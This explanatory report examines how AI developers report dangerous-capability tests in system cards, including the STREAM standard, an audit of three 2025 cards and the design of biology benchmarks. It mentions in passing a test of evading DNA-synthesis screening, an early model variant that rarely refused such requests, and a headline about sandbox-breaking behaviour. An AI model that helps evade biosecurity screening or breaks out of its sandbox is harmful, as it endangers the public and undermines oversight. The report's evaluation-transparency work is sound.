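# Reporting Dangerous-Capability Evaluations in System Cards and Along the AI Supply Chain

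## System cards, dangerous-capability tests and the people who rely on them

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report the model's testing and safeguards. It usually covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that several leading companies cite these results to support claims about how risky a model is. Outsiders often cannot rerun the tests because the developer used private questions or an unreleased version of the model, so they depend heavily on what the developer chose to report.

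### From model cards to system cards

The format started out much smaller. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each machine-learning model they release. They were concerned about error and unfairness. Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. A model card would therefore list the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data behind the tests, and its accuracy for different groups, such as those defined by age, sex or skin type. The paper's two worked examples were cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

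In 2022 Meta used the term "system card" more broadly, for a description of a whole product that combines several models with ordinary software. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA, gives the example of a system that computes a ranking. OpenAI told the agency that it favoured the wider scope because a system's effects depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. Developers still use "model card", "system card" and "model report" for much the same thing. Anthropic's documentation, for example, lists a "Claude 3 model card" next to a "Claude 3.7 system card".

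System cards have become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattacks and model welfare. Anthropic also publishes plain-language summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

System cards have become longer but not more uniform. NTIA found in 2024 that Meta had broken down LLaMA's training data by source but stopped doing so for LLaMA 2, while OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4. Without a common format, readers struggle to tell what a developer does not know from what it prefers not to publish.

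### Benchmarks, uplift studies and red-teaming

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in three main ways, and a result from one of them cannot stand in for a result from another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a defined scoring method. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a harmless one called Bio-Probe. For it, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI can run a test like this on every new model and compare the scores, but the test doesn't measure what a person could do with the model's answers.

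An uplift study addresses that gap by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. For example, sixty students with no laboratory training might each try to grow a clean culture of baker's yeast. A coin toss decides whether each student may use both the model and the internet or the internet alone. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift.

High benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model will help novices. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, whom Hindustan Times quotes in *Silicon meets DNA*, wrote in early 2026 that models were doing increasingly well on biology benchmarks but that it was still unclear whether they helped novices more than the internet did. One possible reason comes from a laboratory study that Active Site ran in 2025, in which the models had not helped novices. Researchers at SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk,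 and the research institute RAND read the participants' transcripts to find out why. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on an open-ended problem to see how much it can help them, and reviewers score the result against written criteria (a rubric). Anthropic's September card includes a benign version. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven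 of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

That last figure is an opinion, not a measurement of uplift. The exercise compared specialists with generalists, but both groups had the model and no group worked without it.

### How a result feeds a release decision

The reasoning in a system card should start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and which model capabilities would help them. The developer uses the threat model to decide what to test. It then compares the test score with a threshold, judges how capable the model is, and uses that judgement to decide which safeguards to apply and who gets access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capability tests, threat modelling and safeguards in separate parts, so readers have to connect them themselves.

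Anthropic's September card allows a reader to follow one case from end to end. The threat model, which Anthropic labels CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Three automated tests stand in for parts of that route:

- On two long virology planning tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
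- On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58. The human baseline, here the average score of a group of experts on the same test, was 0.221.
- On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all ten.

Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and treated it as though it does. It then applied safeguards to keep the model from giving harmful help, including automated filters that check exchanges in real time, controls on who can be exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Anthropic also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft.

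Access to each version depended on its safeguards. Fable 5.1, with stricter filters, went to the general public, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, went to vetted users. The November versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

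"Threshold" can refer here either to the 0.80 mark on one test or to CB-1, which concerns what people could do in the world with the model's help, and the two are easy to confuse. No formula determines from the test score whether a model has reached CB-1, and Anthropic concedes that this is difficult to say with full confidence.

Whether a model reaches a capability threshold can depend on how the test is scored. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October 2026, has the same weights as the company's general model GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports its results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, where OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability is 80%. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. Because refusal training may hide what a model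 knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 85.0%. OpenAI kept the High classification and supplies the model only to organisations it has approved.

A model can reach a dangerous-capability threshold and still be released. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry and its highest threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

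Testing can also lead a developer to change a model's safeguards before release. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection behind one that was already working.

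### Readers and the supply chain

Mitchell and colleagues already had a mixed readership in mind in 2018, from software developers to policymakers and people affected by a model's errors. For dangerous-capability results, four groups matter most, and they come to the card with different decisions to make:

- Members of the public decide whether to use a model and whether to believe the company's assurances about it.
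- Researchers decide whether a result is credible enough to build on, and what to test next.
- Governments decide whether to intervene or prepare defences. McCaslin and colleagues argue that they need good evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little. California and the EU now regulate parts of this disclosure.
- Downstream deployers decide whether to offer the model at all, to whom, and with what protections of their own.

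A downstream deployer is an organisation that hosts or adapts another organisation's model, or builds a product on it. For example, Anthropic developed Claude Fable 5.2, and customers can use it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Business Today notes in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Suppose a software firm rents the model through Amazon, writes standing instructions for it and connects it to a library of laboratory manuals. A publisher then buys the result and sells it as a study aid for biology students. Amazon, the software firm and the publisher are all downstream deployers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group METR, tested the model before release. The publisher, however, probably knows most about who is using the study aid.

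The tested configuration may also differ from the one that reaches the students. Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, claude.ai, where standing safety instructions apply. A firm whose software sends requests to a model through the developer's API may have to write such instructions itself.

A model's behaviour can also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to a fixed set of biology prompts. One Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. This change may be welcome, but a deployer relying on the system card from launch day would not have known about it.

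### Danger, test quality and report quality

Arguments about system cards often conflate whether the model is dangerous, whether the test was good, and whether the report gives readers enough detail to judge the test. McCaslin and colleagues explicitly limit their reporting standard, STREAM, to the last question. A developer could fully meet such a standard and still have run a poor test or released a dangerous model.

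Anthropic candidly reports the weaknesses of its DNA-screening test, so readers can see why they learn little about the danger from its score. The company discloses that its automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically, and that it intends to drop the test.

The same card reports a test of whether the model can run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too near the top to separate one model from another) and because its targets were simulated people.

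A decent test can also be poorly reported. For an earlier model, o3, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but argue that outsiders cannot follow them unless the developer documents them well.

A reader can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find its report inadequate. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a score would have changed it.

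## Reporting standards and how far published system cards meet them

Readers need a list of what a good report contains to judge a report separately from the test behind it. McCaslin and colleagues published one, STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), in August 2025. The three lead authors each built on an older checklist by co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. After that, 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the merged version.

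### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. One group covers elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model behind the test, the scores that would count as evidence for or against the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
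| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key or rubric, and who or what graded the answers, how, and how consistently |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other test conditions |
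| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and under what conditions, or else why there was no such group and what takes its place |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the coming months, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for reporting everything in the "minimum" and a whole point for also reporting all or most of the "full credit" items. Anything short of the minimum usually earns nothing. For example, the minimum for the criterion on statistical uncertainty is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the score. For full credit, the developer must also state how many times it ran the test. A card that gives the number of runs but no measure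 of uncertainty scores zero, because full-credit details cannot make up for a missing minimum.

McCaslin and colleagues included the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. However, they think a card gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion.

The information must also be in the system card itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. For example, if the academics who built a benchmark published experts' scores in their own paper, a developer that uses the benchmark gets no credit for those scores unless its card includes them. This requires some copying, but when McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were often enough for a criterion. Developers may leave out hazardous details if an independent party has seen them and publicly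 vouches for them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make scoring consistent by clarifying the standard's wording after five people used a nearly final version to score two recent system cards. They concede another weakness, which is harder to fix. Developers must disclose some details only where they apply, such as a departure from the scoring method that a benchmark's designers recommend. An outsider who doesn't know about the departure can't deduct points when a developer omits it.

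The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies and points to reporting rules from clinical trials, but neither uplift studies nor red-teaming counts toward the score. A system card could therefore get full marks for its benchmarks while describing its uplift study in one line. This is a serious gap, because benchmarks alone cannot show whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

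### Full marks for a worthless test

An extreme case shows what follows from grading only the reporting. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and tests it with ten multiple-choice questions about the history of brewing. The developer then reports everything:

- An office manager with no training in biology wrote the questions, and nobody checked the answer key.
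- The model answered six of the ten correctly, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.
- There was no human baseline because it would have cost $5,000. Instead, the developer asked two biologists to name a score that would worry them.
- The developer tried only one set of test conditions because it ran out of time.
- Staff had one afternoon to consider the result before launch.

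Nearly all of these admissions earn credit under STREAM. A developer can get full marks for explaining why it had no human baseline or why it didn't vary the test conditions, and for stating how much time its staff had, however little. The hardest criterion to meet would be the one on threat relevance, where the developer must justify the test as a measure of the dangerous capability. But it only has to give a justification and mention major limitations, and readers must judge for themselves whether the justification is sound.

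McCaslin and colleagues accept this result, as long as outside reviewers can see the flaws. Their defence is reasonable, because any biologist could quickly dismiss the brewing test, but not if the developer had reported only "60% on an internal biosecurity benchmark".

The defence is weaker when people see the STREAM score without the card. A customer comparing two models might assume that the one with the higher score is safer, although McCaslin and colleagues warn against this use of STREAM. Developers who care mainly about their score may also have an incentive to choose poor tests, such as the brewing questions. Harmless questions are easy to publish, whereas a test that closely follows the steps of making a weapon requires redactions and outside confirmation. Allowing redaction weakens this incentive but probably doesn't remove it, since arranging outside confirmation takes work.

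### What other standards cover

Guidance on how to test is better suited to ruling out the brewing test than guidance on how to report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft testing guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, which cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Only the last part overlaps much with STREAM. The draft applies to automated benchmarks on any subject, and developers would adopt it voluntarily.

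The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published practices for automated evaluations in July. They cover the mechanics of testing in more detail than STREAM, with sections on designing the test protocol, running elicitation experiments, writing the code, tracking results and debugging. STREAM does not require developers to look for bugs in their tests.

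NIST AI 200-2, a draft, has less to do with system cards. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST's August announcement of the draft, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of any AI system (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Its users could include a hospital choosing a scheduling assistant or an AI company. An organisation using the method starts from its own objectives, which the brewing developer didn't do. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6.

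A third NIST draft, "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", is closer to the subject of system cards. NIST released it in July 2026 and invited comments until September 16. Adoption is voluntary, and NIST explains that the word "shall" in the draft only marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform. NIST reports strong indications from many stakeholders, mostly in industry, that standardising documentation would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read it.

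Unlike STREAM, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a reporting format for general-purpose models based on a review of 68 papers, proposes a way for readers to get mistakes in a card corrected. Developers would publish a form for challenging claims, name the team that must respond, set deadlines, and correct the report or test again when a complaint proves right.

EvalCards also cover three things that STREAM's criteria do not require:

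- The languages tested. A model's answers to English questions may say little about how it responds in Swahili.
- The types of input and output tested, such as text or images.
- Risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name and a link to the assessment of the version in question.

Filling in the format can show what a developer has not reported. Dhar and colleagues completed an example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their example lists 63 languages and results on eleven capability benchmarks, but every entry under safety evaluations and outside risk assessments is "N.A.". A reader could easily miss that absence in a long prose document. But like STREAM, the format does not require anyone to run a test.

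*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, argues that forms which developers fill in by hand duplicate work, and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues therefore built a tool that collects published results and benchmark descriptions from existing databases and combines them into one record.

The tool traces each score to the exact test that produced it. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on one subset of a 500-question version of that mathematics benchmark. This matters for dangerous-capability tests too, because developers have used easier and harder versions of the same virology test. The reporting framework behind the tool also covers contamination (test questions that leaked into the training data), gaming of the test, ethics for human participants,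 and maintenance of the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues made only some of these items fields in the tool because developers seldom publish the rest.

This approach conflicts with STREAM's rule that everything must be in one document. Collecting the information automatically seems better for public benchmarks, because the details already exist elsewhere and copying them into every card wastes effort. STREAM's rule makes more sense for dangerous-capability tests, whose questions are often private, so the card may be the only source of information about them.

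In comparing their project with earlier proposals, Reuel and colleagues also class the STREAM and Audit Cards formats as partial reporting frameworks that do not include a structured record of test runs, descriptions of benchmarks or continuous monitoring.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied version 1 of STREAM, then the latest version, to three system cards in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of that spring. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about ChemBio tests to allow a useful comparison.

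For most tests, two of the three authors independently checked each criterion, noted the passages they relied on and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve differences, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. For lack of time, only one author first assessed the Gemini card, though all three discussed it afterwards. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the results.

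They counted 23 criteria, although STREAM has 28. They do not explain the difference, but it is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to autograders (language models that score another model's answers), and a test usually has only one kind of grader. Three others apply if there is a human baseline, and two if there isn't. Counting one set of grader criteria and the three criteria for a human baseline gives 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, so without a human baseline only 19 criteria apply, which is the total that Reed and colleagues use for two of Gemini's tests.

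Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one of the three cards for at least one test. Another eight were only partly met, and no card met the remaining seven. Combining the best entries from all three cards overstates how well the individual cards did, but a hypothetical card made up of those entries would still score only 12 of 23 points, counting half a point for each partly met criterion.

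Results for individual tests were lower:

| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test, from a set on biology research | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 | 26% |

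Some of the gaps looked easy to close. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores. Each could have improved its card by adding what a competitor already reported. In other cases the developer only needed to look up the number of questions or the experts' results in the benchmark's original paper.

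The seven criteria that no card met are more worrying. They include giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Readers can hardly tell whether a private test requires a model to recall facts or plan an experiment unless they see a sample question. They also need the elicitation details to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort to draw out its abilities. And if a developer never states which results would have changed its conclusion, readers cannot rule out that it would have reached the same one whatever the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld some of this information for security or commercial reasons, or may not have thought to include it.

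Three cards cannot represent the industry, and because the authors picked unusually detailed ones, typical reporting was probably worse. All three companies wrote their cards before STREAM existed, so the results describe their habits at the time, not their willingness to follow a standard. The auditors all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

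### System cards in 2026

The autumn 2026 disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared informally and without scoring against the same six groups, give some support to that impression.

Anthropic's September card does fairly well on threat relevance because it links its automated tests to a described type of attacker. The meaning of the scores is less clear. Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 on its planning tasks "notable", which is weaker than calling it strong evidence of a dangerous capability. Full credit requires a developer to state which threat model each test informs, so OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, which presents threat models and tests separately, may fall short.

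OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose useful details about how they built and scored their tests, such as the size of OpenAI's Bio-Probe and the scoring flaws in Anthropic's DNA-screening test.

OpenAI's second score for GPT-Rosalind-6, which counts refusals as correct answers, helps readers judge elicitation. If both scores come from the same runs, the model refused 6.7% of the questions, so refusals could have hidden some knowledge, but not much.

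STREAM has three criteria on human baselines. The expert average that Anthropic gives for its virology questions would satisfy the minimum for one of them. The other two concern who the experts were and the conditions they worked under, including how much time they had and what resources they could use.

The interpretation of results has improved less evenly. Anthropic connects its tests on known weapons to a conclusion, and that conclusion to its safeguards. But thezvi complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its novel-weapons decision, and Reed and colleagues had found the same omission in all three cards a year earlier. They had also noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and suggested that it share them more publicly. The 80% mark for GPT-Rosalind-6 is one such threshold, now public, but readers cannot tell from a mark on one test which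 combination of results would change the overall classification.

Independent figures from 2026 suggest that elicitation remains a weak point in AI reporting generally. Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompting or generation settings. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. The live version of the tool, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, shows at least one detail missing from 78% of results. This figure may be lower partly because the tool counts only details that apply to the test in question.

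These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, including mathematics and coding, so they cannot show how well developers report dangerous-capability tests in particular, but they do show why the missing details matter. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. If dangerous-capability tests vary as much, a different set-up could easily have moved the 0.81 that Anthropic's model scored on one planning task below the 0.80 mark.

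## How the questions were built

Changing the questions can change a score as much as changing the set-up can. To interpret a result, readers need to know what the test is a proxy for, who wrote it, which questions the model answered and in what form. They also need to see at least one typical question.

### What the test stands for

Developers use virology questions as a proxy for abilities they can't safely test directly, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to explain what the questions are a proxy for. At a minimum, a system card must describe the threat model, including the means of attack (such as a known or a novel pathogen), and give readers enough information to infer which threat model each test informs. For full credit, the developer must state explicitly which threat model each test informs, briefly justify the test and mention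 any major limitations.

In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that wants to make a known dangerous pathogen. The imaginary developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for this group, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments. It admits that the questions don't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. Readers can then challenge each step. For example, someone who thinks novices fail mainly for lack of equipment will find a high score less worrying.

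Readers who don't know how the questions were built might apply a score to the wrong threat. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports an average score of 0.45 on "creative biology" questions from SecureBio. These questions are about engineering harmless organisms, and Anthropic uses them as a weak proxy for developing novel weapons. They would be a poor guide to whether a novice could copy a known pathogen. Anthropic explains all this and adds that it doesn't know what score should count as a pass, so a careful reader is unlikely to overinterpret the result.

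### A private test with no sample question

Anthropic tells readers less about another test in the same card, a private set of "bioweapons knowledge questions". It does report that Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience wrote the 33 questions and that outside experts graded the answers by hand. Anthropic would have considered the result concerning if the model had matched or exceeded human experts on at least 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17.

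But Anthropic describes the content only as knowledge about biological weapons, including specific steps in making them. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from this whether the model had to retrieve facts or reason and plan. They also can't tell whether graders would give a high-level summary a good grade or expected fine technical detail.

In a test about bread, a recall question might be "What temperature kills yeast?" A planning question might describe a cold kitchen, one small oven and an order for 40 loaves by 7 a.m., and require a schedule.

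If all 33 of Anthropic's questions were about facts, a score of 17 would not be very surprising. Language models are trained on far more text than any specialist has read, and a model can know more facts than an expert while still being far from able to guide a novice. If every question required a plan, the same score would mean that the model had planned better than specialists on about half the questions. Many readers would find that alarming, even though the score is well below Anthropic's threshold.

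A single sample question would probably show which reading is more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact sensitive parts of the question and its answer as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their invented example removes the pathogen, the gene and the protocol. Readers can still tell that the task takes more than simple recall, because the model had to write a step-by-step procedure and two of the deleted passages ran to about 600 and 450 words.

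For full credit, the developer must also state whether the sample is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. The invented question is close to average, at the 54th percentile for difficulty. If a developer instead showed one of its easiest questions without saying so, readers would underestimate the test's difficulty, and a low score would reassure them more than it should.

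### Who wrote the questions, and which ones the model answered

A developer that writes its own test can make it easier or harder, intentionally or not. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want the card to name the organisation that designed the test. If the developer designed or modified it, the card must also give the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key or grading criteria. If the developer and an outside firm built the test together, the developer must explain its role.

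Even experienced authors write flawed questions, so readers also need to know who checked the questions and what the checks found. For the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic worked with the company Faculty.ai on six computational biology tasks meant to require specialist software and long chains of reasoning. While running them, Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some of them by searching the literature or recalling training data. If Anthropic had left this out, readers would have mistaken good recall for skill in analysing new pathogens.

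The number of questions affects how precise a score can be, but readers also need to know whether the developer used the whole test. Suppose a model gets 90% of a benchmark's 100 recall questions right and 50% of its 100 troubleshooting questions. Its score on the full test is 70%, but the developer could truthfully report anything from 50% to 90% by changing the mix of recall and troubleshooting questions.

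McCaslin and colleagues note that cutting a broad test down to the capability of interest can make it more relevant to the threat, but that picking only unusually hard questions can set the bar too high. They want the developer to state the size of the original test and how it chose the subset. For instance, Anthropic used only four parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on biology research from FutureHouse. Anthropic named all four and explained that it considered them the most relevant to expert-level skill.

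### How the model had to answer

ProtocolQA is one of those four parts. Each question presents a common published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and describes the failed result. The answer must be a way to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple choice. For the *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025), OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 questions and had the models write short answers.

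OpenAI reported this change clearly. It named the original benchmark, described the new format and explained why it made the change. It also had 19 scientists with PhDs take the new version, so that it didn't have to compare the models with people who had seen the answer options. It warned that the models might have picked up information from online discussions of the original questions. Reed and colleagues single this out as a good example of reporting, although OpenAI didn't show a sample question or state whether the 108 questions were the whole set.

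The change from multiple choice to open answers matters partly because guessing raises multiple-choice scores. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Open answers are closer to the help a novice would need, because someone whose experiment has failed has no list of options to choose from.

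Multiple-choice questions aren't always easier than open ones, though. In a "multiple-select" test, the model must choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so random guessing succeeds only about 3% of the time. Some test designers have found this format harder for models than open questions, where fluent writing can hide gaps in a model's knowledge.

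SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how the question format can change the conclusion. In its o3 card, OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. When SecureBio tested the same two models with multiple-select questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio recommended using multiple-select only after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned departing from that recommendation.

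The two versions also need different human baselines. OpenAI reports an average human score of 40% for its version, while Anthropic reports 22.1% for the multiple-select version. Comparing the model's 59% on OpenAI's version with Anthropic's 22.1% baseline would greatly exaggerate the model's lead over people.

### The same test described twice

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its model can help beginners grow baker's yeast. It could report the result in one sentence:

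> On an internal laboratory-skills benchmark written by experts, the model scored 70%.

Or it could write a paragraph that meets STREAM's criteria on the test material:

> This test measures whether the model can tell a beginner why a yeast culture has failed and what to do next. It informs our "home baker" scenario, in which one person with no laboratory training and $200 of equipment tries to keep a pure culture of ordinary baker's yeast. We test troubleshooting because the microbiologists we consulted told us that most beginners give up after their first spoiled culture. The test does not show whether a beginner could carry out the advice. Two microbiologists with PhDs, both employees of a yeast manufacturer, wrote 60 questions with answers. Two university microbiologists then checked them, and we dropped ten questions on which the four disagreed. We gave the model 40 of the remaining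 50 questions, chosen at random. It wrote one to three sentences per question and got no credit for partly correct answers. It answered 28 correctly (70%). A sample question is "After two days, a plate of yeast has smooth cream-coloured colonies and one fuzzy green patch. What is the patch, and how can the beginner still get a pure culture?" The sample answer is "The patch is mould. Take a little yeast from a colony far away from it and spread it on a fresh, sterile plate." This question covers a typical topic but is easier than about two-thirds of the questions.

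The single sentence would also be true if the model had picked the right name for seven out of ten yeast species from a list. The paragraph rules this out and gives readers details they can criticize. They might object that employees of a yeast manufacturer know little about what goes wrong in a home kitchen, or that a wrong answer could be worse than no answer. The paragraph is about 200 words longer than the sentence, and the developer could reuse most of those words for its next model.

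### Keeping published questions out of training data

Developers can object to publishing test questions because of contamination. A later model might reproduce the answers from its training data and score highly without having the skill.

Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example is much less risky than publishing the whole test, and preserves most of the benefit of keeping the rest private. The arithmetic supports them, because if Anthropic had published one of its 33 questions, memorising it could have raised a later model's score by at most one question, or about three percentage points. Anthropic could have avoided even that increase by not counting the published question. Contamination therefore seems a weak reason for showing no sample at all, and redaction addresses the separate worry that a question might itself be hazardous.

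Developers can also reduce the risk by writing questions after training the model, provided they tell readers when they wrote them. OpenAI did something similar for tests of whether a model behaves as intended. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which of these tests it had built after training. The unpublished results in OpenAI's Bio-Probe offer similar protection, because a model can't have read about an experiment that nobody has written up.

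### Good questions that measure the wrong thing

A test can have expert authors, careful checks and a full description and still be a poor proxy for laboratory work, as ProtocolQA illustrates. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the errors in its protocols were inserted artificially, and it isn't clear how closely these resemble the mistakes people make in practice. Someone following a published protocol can also look up the correct version. OpenAI's switch to open-ended answers made the test more realistic in one respect but didn't fix either problem.

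Ho and Berg examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk, and compared the three public benchmarks that appeared most often:

| Benchmark | What the questions cover | How well it measures practical knowledge | Saturated by June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images | Best of the three, because it targets know-how that people can't easily find online | No, the top score was 43.8% |
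| LAB-Bench | General research tasks, such as correcting protocols and working with DNA sequences | Less well, because it uses published information and more artificial problems | Largely |
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and other fields | Poorly, because many questions resemble a science quiz | Largely |

WMDP's weakness is understandable, since its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, not to measure laboratory skill.

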